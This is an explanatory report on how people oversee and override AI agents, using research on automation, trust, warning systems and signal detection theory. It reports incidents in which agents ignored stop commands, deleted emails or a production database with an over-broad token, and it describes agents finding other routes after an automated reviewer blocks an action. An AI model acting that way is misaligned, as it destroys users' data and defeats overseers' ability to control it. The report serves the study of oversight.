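# Conditional reliance and overrides in human oversight of AI agents

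## Delegating to an AI agent and keeping the power to step in

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only giving advice. People who hand work to an agent usually let most of its actions pass but keep the power to step in. An override is any human act that stops, changes or reverses what an agent proposed, is doing or has done. The overseer is the person who can override the agent, whether a user or someone assigned to the role. Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from software development, where agents spread early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found 31% of developers using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that found 59% in April 2026.

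### Acting and advising

An advisory system leaves a person to decide whether to act on its output. For example, a program may mark a suspect region on a head scan, but a doctor reads the scan and can disregard the mark. An agent acts on its own output and then builds on the results, so an early mistake may have affected everything after it by the time anyone checks. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can also delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving any sign in the code that the agent hands back.

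The people who build an agent partly decide how far it gets before anyone checks its work. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator shares the work; a consultant gives direction when the agent asks for it; an approver signs off on actions; an observer mostly watches. On this view, a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action still has low autonomy. When Wu and colleagues piloted these grades, participants found them slow and difficult to interpret, and the researchers then switched to a plain five-point scale. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a user can move through several of these roles in an afternoon.

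### Where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a shop's customer records into a new database format.

The developer can start by asking for a plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a proposal, but normally doesn't edit the source code until the developer approves. The developer can rewrite the plan in a text editor or send it back with comments. This is one of the easiest ways to override an agent, because the agent is waiting for approval and there is little to undo. But the developer needs to understand the task well enough to spot a problem from a description alone, such as a step that would lose customers' order history.

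Once the work begins, the developer may get permission prompts. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. The developer can block even an irreversible action this way, because it has not happened yet. But this requires reading the command and predicting its effect before approving it. Repeating this many times a day, perhaps fifty, leads to approval fatigue.

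Many developers now see few of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most of its paid plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. When that check blocks a command, the block is not an override in the sense used here, because the user decided to hand over the checking but did not decide to block the command.

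The developer can interrupt the agent while it runs, but only if someone is watching, there is enough time between the first sign of trouble and the damage, and the stop command works. Any of these conditions can fail. *Incident 1542* (2026) in the AI Incident Database concerns Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, who had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to ask for approval before acting. By Yue's account, the agent lost that instruction when it condensed the record of its earlier work, tried to delete emails, and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue had to end the program from the computer hosting it.

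In another case, nobody had time to send a stop command. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports what happened to PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. An agent running in the code editor Cursor hit a problem with its login credentials during a routine task and took about nine seconds to delete the firm's production database, the live one that its customers depended on.

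A developer who dislikes what the agent has produced can also take over the task. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, the developer can respond to a review by teaching the agent what to change or by fixing the code by hand. Fixing it by hand is more demanding, because the developer needs the skill to do the job and a good understanding of the state the agent left it in. Some designs don't offer this option, such as the consultant role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where the user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take control.

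How far the developer can then reverse the result depends on what the agent did. Claude Code saves a snapshot of the code before each message from the user, and the developer can rewind to any recent one. Anthropic warns that rewinding undoes only edits made with the agent's own file-editing tools. It does not undo changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. In the example of the shop, the developer could restore the script that converts the records, but if the agent had already run it, the records would stay converted.

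PocketOS got its data back because Railway, the company that hosted its database, keeps off-site backups for disasters. Abdelwahab explains the deletion from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used the API, the interface for programs, where deletions took effect immediately. After recovering the data, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, a change it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This gave overseers a usable override that they had lacked before, whatever their skill or intentions.

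Finally, the developer can restrict what the agent may do in future. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a tool or command in every mode, including the one that skips the other checks. Writing a good rule takes broader understanding than refusing one command, because the developer has to work out which class of action to forbid and how the agent might reach the same result another way. The agent at PocketOS had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole Railway account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

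In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) put restrictions of this kind in a separate layer of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects a single output, while systemic oversight changes the system, or the conditions around it, to affect later outputs. The researchers argue that in both layers, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. European law already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but a legal duty alone does not provide this understanding or control.

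### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

The ways a person can override an agent depend on when they check on it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents at four points: they set controls before the start, planned with the agent, monitored it live, and reviewed its work at the end. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so developers elsewhere may divide their effort differently.

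Approving each action beforehand lets the overseer block a harmful one before it happens, but the agent can then work only as fast as the overseer can review its actions. Approval prompts also show actions one at a time, and a command that looks harmless on its own can be wrong as part of a sequence.

Developers who watch an agent work read its reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear. When they spot a fundamental problem, they stop the run and go back to planning. But *The Work Behind Delegation* also includes a separate "Wait" stage, because developers often look away. Some start another agent in the meantime, and one participant reported doing other work or watching YouTube.

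Checking an agent's work after it finishes interferes least with the agent and lets the overseer see the whole result. But the overseer can catch only problems that left a trace, and can repair only what can still be undone. Reviewers also take shortcuts. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agent-written code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

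A survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people who are careful at one point are not always careful at the others. Of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative, so the figure may not hold for developers in general. But because the survey compares two habits in the same people, it is fairly good evidence that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits.

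### Trust and reliance

Whether people step in depends partly on whether they trust the agent, but trust is different from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the overseer lets the agent's action or output stand.

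Trust and reliance don't always go together. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI, notes that people may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. So a developer who approves a command may do so because they trust the agent, or only because they have a deadline to meet.

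Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's work when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong work, and under-reliance is rejecting right work. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking.

Raees and Papangelis also caution against judging people by their results. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well merely by complying. No one could tell from their approvals whether they would have caught a mistake.

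### The problem in older automation

Researchers encountered most of these difficulties long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where engineers had automated routine operation and left operators to monitor the process and take over in abnormal conditions. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of this, whereas an operator who has to step in at once must act on minimal information.

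Monitoring was no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

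The parallel with coding agents is imperfect, since a developer can usually pause an agent without harm, while nobody can switch off an aircraft in the air. But one of Bainbridge's worries applies directly to coding agents. She suspected that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Thirteen of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, so they learned the work before agents could do it.

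In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people go wrong with automation: misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Misuse leads people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. They traced much disuse to alarms that go off when nothing is wrong, often because designers set the sensitivity without considering how rare the danger was.

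Lee and See collected cases of both too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit they could have brought. Lee and See proposed calibration, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do, since raising trust beyond that level is no improvement.

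A ship that runs aground has gone wrong by anyone's standard, and Bainbridge could suggest displays that show operators the target values for their process. Much of what people now delegate to agents has no target value. Developers told Wu and colleagues that they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A developer may find an approach unsuitable because it will fail or because they would rather do it another way, and the two refusals look the same to an observer. The developer's employer might count either one as proof that supervision is working. Approvals are just as hard to interpret, since the person may have studied the command, misjudged it or never looked at it. It is therefore unclear what an override, or the absence of one, shows.

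## Conditional reliance: accepting by default and intervening on cause

Conditional reliance is a policy of accepting an agent's actions by default and intervening when certain conditions or cues appear. For example, a developer who allows forty commands and stops the forty-first usually has a reason for treating that one differently. Perhaps it involved the live database or didn't match the plan. Knowing someone's policy makes it much easier to interpret what they override and what they allow.

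### The rule and its three answers

Such a policy is a rule with two inputs, the situation and the evidence. The situation includes what the action could affect and whether anyone could undo it. The evidence might be the wording of the command or a warning on the screen. Each combination leads to one of three responses: let the action pass, look closer, or override it. In the example of the shop's customer records, the developer might allow the agent to read any file but inspect the conversion script before it runs and refuse any command that deletes records. After looking closer, the developer applies the rule again with the new evidence.

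Looking takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss on average than it costs:

chance the action is bad × chance a look reveals it × damage prevented > cost of looking

Suppose that one in 500 such scripts would corrupt the records, that repairs would take 40 hours, and that a developer who checked the script would spot the fault half the time. Checking each script would then save an average of 2.4 minutes of repair work, which justifies a one-minute check but not a five-minute one. A sensible rule for when to check therefore depends on more than the agent's accuracy. An agent with the same error rate needs much less checking when it works on a test copy that someone can restore in ten minutes.

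Users who accept everything or check everything respond the same way in every situation, so their reliance is not conditional. A product can also limit which rules its users can follow for when to intervene. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reviewed existing agents and found that they typically ran a task from start to finish, with users inspecting only the final result. Users of such a product can have a rule about results but will struggle to apply one to individual steps.

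Trust may influence the rule but doesn't determine it. Two developers can trust an agent equally and still check it differently because only one of them works with live customer data.

Appropriate reliance is a judgement about outcomes, whereas conditional reliance describes the rule that led to them. Even a good rule will sometimes let a bad action through, because it saves effort by leaving some actions unread, and a careless rule can have a perfect record for months if the agent makes no mistakes. The rule itself should therefore be judged by how it would handle the actions the agent might plausibly take, including those it hasn't taken yet.

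Developers set in advance some of the rules for when to intervene, for example by blocking certain commands. The rest are usually unwritten and can change from one hour to the next.

### Two people who never override

Suppose Ruth and Omar each supervise an agent for a month, and neither overrides anything. Ruth reads every command that changes data and finds nothing wrong. Omar stops looking on the first day and accepts everything. Ruth relies on the agent conditionally, but nothing has met her conditions for an override. Their override records are identical, and will differ only if the agent takes a bad action and Ruth stops it.

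More detailed records of interventions don't solve this problem. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often a user took over from a web-browsing agent, how many steps the user took relative to the agent, when in the task this happened, and whether the agent got control back. These measures can separate someone who makes small corrections throughout from someone who takes over near the end and finishes the job. But Ruth and Omar never intervene, so both score zero on the first two measures, and the other two don't apply.

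Both kinds of inaction occur in practice. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) classified what people did during 255 turns of work with an agent in a shared creative workspace. In about 30% of turns, people immediately left the agent to work on its own, and in another 14% they only watched, a difference that an override log would not show.

To tell Ruth from Omar before something goes wrong, an employer would need evidence of what they looked at. It could record which commands they opened, though someone can open a command without reading it. It could also insert a seeded error, a known bad action among ordinary ones, and see who catches it. The result might not hold for long, because a month without trouble could lead Ruth to behave like Omar, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests.

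### What people condition on

Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) based their permission decisions on the scope of an action, its risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether they could undo the action and work out afterwards what had happened.

High stakes alone may not make people want a say in what an agent does. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using the agent OpenClaw, students wanted confirmation about as much for the task the researchers had framed as highest-stakes as for the low-stakes tasks. They wanted it more for a task that was harder to reverse and visible to other people, but the tasks differed in several ways at once, so the researchers could not tell which difference mattered.

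Looking closely only at irreversible actions takes little of an overseer's time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, the estimate relies on how the AI model Claude classified each action, and some reversible actions do lasting harm because nobody notices them in time.

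People also base their decisions on the agent's record, though they learn from it slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed separately for each task. On each trial, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted independently, and their choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. They changed those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, requires.

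Users also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Believing the AI to be ten points more accurate at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three to four points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since the same system does all the tasks and its skill at one may be evidence of its skill at another. But carrying too much over is risky with an agent. A developer who has watched it write good code for weeks may be too relaxed the first time it works on a database.

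Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that time pressure and fatigue also affect checking. Unlike risk, neither indicates whether an action is bad. A deadline leaves less time for checking, so it can be reasonable to skip some low-risk checks. Fatigue is harder to defend as a reason to skip checks, because a tired person may also stop reading the dangerous commands.

The amount of work can also reduce human involvement. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where one might expect a greater need for it. One explanation it offers is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

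Finally, people respond to cues in the work itself, and they can't list all of these cues in advance. Participants in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* sometimes discovered their preferences only by watching the agent work, especially preferences about how something should look.

The agent can cue the overseer by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help an overseer who isn't watching, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. An overseer who looks only when asked will miss mistakes the agent makes confidently. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

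### What people want to delegate and what they want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

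| Area of life | Average amount people wanted AI to do (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Respondents wanted to hand over part of the task in most ratings, all of it in 15% and none of it in 16%. Ratings were somewhat more divided in personal finance, where 17% favoured handing over everything and nearly 19% favoured handing over nothing.

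Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted somewhat more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and slightly less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling.

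Surprisingly, a task's consequences for the respondent's own long-term well-being or identity, or for other people's well-being, did not predict the answers once the model included everything else. Stakes may still matter, because they may influence the answers through trust and the area of life, which the model already accounted for. For example, people trusted AI least with mental health, perhaps because they thought a mistake there would do serious harm.

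The survey also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. Some answered with conditional rules. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", and another wanted it to act alone except on "major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and write that participants often favoured it.

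Their own count supports that claim less strongly. Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval, choice or the power to override for the person. Far more asked the AI to help or guide them (66%) or to carry out the task (48%), and about a quarter asked for both. People may take the power to step in for granted, or may not think about it until an agent does something they dislike. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most respondents knew AI well. The survey is therefore better evidence of where people want an agent's help than of when they would stop it.

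### Acting on a warning and trusting its silence

Many overseers use a warning system to find possible problems. They must decide what to do both when it sounds an alarm and when it doesn't.

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a detection task resembling the control of a production plant, with a warning indicator to help. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. From these results, Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. Compliance is acting when the warning sounds, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. This report calls Meyer's narrower kind of reliance "reliance on silence", since reliance elsewhere means letting an agent's action stand for any reason. Like reliance in general, compliance and reliance on silence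 describe behaviour without specifying its cause, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out.

Compliance and reliance on silence can change independently because they depend on different probabilities. Compliance should depend on how likely a flagged action is to be bad, and reliance on silence on how likely an unflagged action is to be good.

Suppose an automated reviewer checks 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. It flags 40 actions, 16 of them bad, so 40% of its flags are right. Four bad actions remain among the 960 it lets through, or one in 240. If its designers make it flag more readily, it might flag 190 actions and catch 19 of the bad ones. Only 10% of its flags are then right, but just one bad action remains among the 810 it lets through. This gives the overseer more reason to check a flag before acting on it and to leave unflagged actions alone.

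If people followed this logic, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which failed 40 times in 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded falsely 32 times. The rest had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. The researchers told students with a faulty alarm which kind of error to expect.

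As predicted, students whose alarm missed failures responded to a true alarm as fast as those with a perfect alarm, in about 0.4 seconds, but tracked the target less well. This was apparently because they kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent.

False alarms hurt performance more than the logic predicts. Students took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target less well while the alarm was silent, even though silence always meant nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to see the whole system as unreliable.

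Each group had only about eight students, and both faulty alarms were wrong in 40% of trials. Evidence from driving simulators is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and the researchers cite other studies in which compliance stayed similar despite different rates of false alarms. So false alarms can make people distrust silence as well as alarms, but it is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory.

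### When an automated reviewer checks the agent

Coding agents now have warning systems of this kind. The code editor Cursor, for example, uses an automated reviewer that blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. When it blocks an action, it first sends the agent an explanation instead of interrupting the user, and the agent can then narrow the action, choose another tool or drop the step. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use this reviewer.

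A user complies with the reviewer by stopping or inspecting the actions it flags, and relies on its silence by leaving the rest alone. But silence can mean several things in this design. The reviewer may have checked the action and approved it. It may not have checked the action at all, because many commands are on a permitted list or run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits damage. Or it may have blocked an earlier attempt, and the agent then found another way. A user might be happy to ignore a routine command but would want to know that the agent had just tried something the reviewer refused. If the product shows all these cases as silence, the user can't treat them differently.

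A reviewer's silence doesn't prove that an action is safe, either. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the reviewer in Claude Code would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of test cases. If one action in 1,000 is bad and the reviewer misses 11% of those, about one action in 9,000 is bad and unflagged. Silence would be much less reassuring if the agent went wrong more often or was reading text planted by an attacker.

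A user who stops an action that nothing flagged must have noticed something or wanted something different, whereas a user who stops an action the reviewer flagged may simply be following the flag. An unprompted override is therefore better evidence that the user was paying attention, though it doesn't show that they were right.

### Whether experienced users supervise better

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, full auto-approval, in which the user approves nothing by hand, became more common as people gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

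More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs attention. The company adds that experienced users may have better instincts for when to intervene. If so, they have moved from checking everything to conditional reliance and have become good at it. The news site The Decoder saw less of a change, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone.

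Some direct evidence supports Anthropic's interpretation. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. These figures combine all users, so they don't show whether experienced users chose better moments to interrupt.

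The increase could instead come from the loss of the prompts. Users who turn them off can no longer refuse an action before it happens, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent mid-task. Suppose experience changed only how often people turned prompts off, and that this share rose from 20% to 40%. For the interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with prompts off and only 1% with prompts on. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the loss of prompts probably explains only part of the increase. It could explain more if many users also allowed certain types of action without turning off every prompt.

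Harder tasks are another possible cause, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Its data show that people interrupt more as their goals become more complex. Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that the average session's work became 27% more valuable between October 2025 and April 2026. This is only weak evidence that harder tasks are the cause, because the study compares all users at different dates and doesn't follow people as they gain experience.

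Interruptions per turn are hard to compare when turns differ in length, because a longer turn gives the user more chances to object. In the later study, a typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. If experienced users' turns were longer by the same proportion, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic rated expertise by how well people seemed to understand the task, and an expert in accounting can be new to Claude Code.

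The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The February study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted more even as beginners, while people who found the tool frustrating may have quit and so be missing from the later figures. The later study offers weak evidence of such quitting. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else, but those who abandoned a session may have kept using the product.

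Researchers could help separate these explanations by following the same people over time and comparing turns of similar length and difficulty with the same prompt settings. This would show whether experience makes people interrupt more. To show that experience makes them better supervisors, researchers would also need to know which turns contained mistakes and how many of those mistakes each group caught.

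The number of overrides can change even when the quality of supervision doesn't, because it also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. According to Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, or because they had stopped looking for them.

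## Signal detection theory: separating skill from readiness to intervene

If people override an agent less often even though it makes as many mistakes as before, they may have become worse at noticing mistakes, or they may want stronger evidence before they step in. Signal detection theory measures these separately. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy traces the theory to 1950s work on signals passing through noisy communication channels. Psychologists took it up to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and researchers have since used it to analyse the work of baggage screeners and doctors who read medical images.

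### Four outcomes and two rates

The theory starts with an action that is either good or bad and an overseer who either overrides or accepts it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Hit | Miss |
| Good action | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of bad actions that the overseer overrides. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good actions that the overseer overrides. The other two rates follow from these, since an overseer who catches 60% of bad actions must miss 40%. Combining H and F with the base rate, the share of the agent's actions that are bad, gives the override rate:

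override rate = base rate × H + (1 − base rate) × F

The number of overrides isn't enough to work out how many bad actions an overseer caught. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are bad and the overseer overrides 40. The overseer may have caught six bad actions and stopped 34 good ones, or caught none and stopped 40 good ones.

A hit rate alone cannot show how skilled an overseer is. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test in which people see 25 faces they have studied and say whether they recognise each one. Someone who says yes every time scores 100%, but could have an excellent memory or none at all. Similarly, if an employer tested overseers with seeded errors and counted only the errors they caught, anyone who rejected everything would get full marks. The employer also needs to know how many good actions each overseer stopped.

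### Two curves and a line between them

In Landy's example, a person on a foggy street hears what might be footsteps, sees a faint outline and wonders whether somebody is approaching. The theory assumes that the person combines all such clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. An overseer might do the same with an unfamiliar file path, a deletion command and a step that wasn't in the plan.

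Bad actions usually produce stronger evidence of trouble than good ones, but a command that deletes temporary files can look alarming, and one that corrupts customer records can look routine. A plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, with good actions on the left and bad actions on the right. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves have the same width.

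The overseer picks a point on this scale, the criterion, and overrides any action if the evidence against that action is stronger than the criterion. Because the curves overlap, no criterion separates all the bad actions from the good ones. If the overseer moves the criterion to the left, they catch more bad actions but also stop more good ones.

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the overseer can tell bad actions from good ones. Response bias, or c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the criterion. A higher c means the overseer needs more evidence to intervene and overrides fewer actions, both good and bad.

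These curves cannot be observed directly, but H and F determine where they lie. The calculation uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A share p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose an overseer overrides 84% of bad actions and 16% of good ones. The criterion must be one standard deviation below the peak for bad actions, because 84% of that curve lies to its right. By the same reasoning, it must be one standard deviation above the peak for good actions. The peaks are therefore two standard deviations apart, and the criterion is halfway between them. The general formulas are:

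d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For this overseer, d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0.

Wixted compares a person who has these rates with another who has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. The second person also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. Both can tell the two kinds of item apart equally well, but the second is readier to say yes. On an equal mix of items, the first person gets 84% right and the second only 74%, so a simple accuracy score makes the second look less skilled. If these were overseers, more training in reading code might not fix the second one's main problem. It might help more to explain the consequences of needless interruptions.

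*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that AI recommendations can change people's criterion without much effect on their accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence than unaided participants to say that the theme was present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly. However, each person completed only ten practice trials and ten test trials, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

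Tests of overseers often have small samples because bad actions are scarce. An overseer who catches five of ten seeded errors will have a d′ about half a point lower than one who catches seven with the same false-alarm rate, but a difference of two errors could easily be luck. Someone who catches all ten has no calculable d′, because z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, adds half a case to each count to avoid this problem. Ten hits out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. This correction makes d′ calculable but doesn't make up for a short test, and the paper recommends estimating sensitivity across several checking tasks.

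### Where an ideal overseer would draw the line

Sensitivity limits what an overseer can achieve, but the overseer still has to choose a criterion for intervening. The best choice depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose that after looking at an action, the overseer thinks there is a chance p that it is bad. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Overriding is therefore the better choice when

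p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the overseer should override any action with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being bad. Most actions near that threshold will be fine.

The left-hand side is the odds that the action is bad. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before looking, P(bad)/P(good), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often bad actions produce such evidence than good ones do. Rearranging the inequality shows that the overseer should override when the likelihood ratio exceeds

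β* = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In this formula, the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to override a good action than to accept it, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to accept a bad action than to override it.

The last step turns β* into a position on the evidence scale. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero at the midpoint and rises by d′ with each standard deviation to the right. The best criterion is therefore

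c* = ln β* / d′

Landy derives the same result but measures the criterion from the peak for good actions, which adds d′/2 to the answer.

Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication in β* into addition, so the base rate and the costs each shift the criterion by a separate amount, often in opposite directions. Landy describes this difficulty for airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which favours a high criterion, but missing one would be a disaster, which favours a low one. Someone supervising a fairly reliable agent that can delete a database faces much the same difficulty.

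### A thousand actions, ten of them bad

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and its overseer has a d′ of 2. An overseer this skilled, shown one good action and one bad one, could pick out the bad one about 92% of the time. A needless stop wastes one minute, and a missed bad action takes 20 minutes to repair.

There are 99 good actions for every bad one, so β* = 99 × 1/20 = 4.95. The natural logarithm of 4.95 is about 1.6, and dividing that by 2 gives a c* of about 0.8.

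The peak for bad actions is one standard deviation to the right of the midpoint, so this criterion is 0.2 standard deviations below that peak. About 58% of the curve for bad actions lies beyond the criterion, so the overseer catches about 6 of the 10. The criterion is also 1.8 standard deviations above the peak for good actions. Only 3.6% of good actions produce evidence that strong, but that is still about 36 of the 990.

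The table repeats the calculation for two other costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion (c*) | Bad actions caught, of 10 | Good actions stopped, of 990 | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | about 1 | less than 1 | about 67% |
| 20 | 0.8 | about 6 | about 36 | about 14% |
| 200 | −0.35 | about 9 | about 255 | about 3% |

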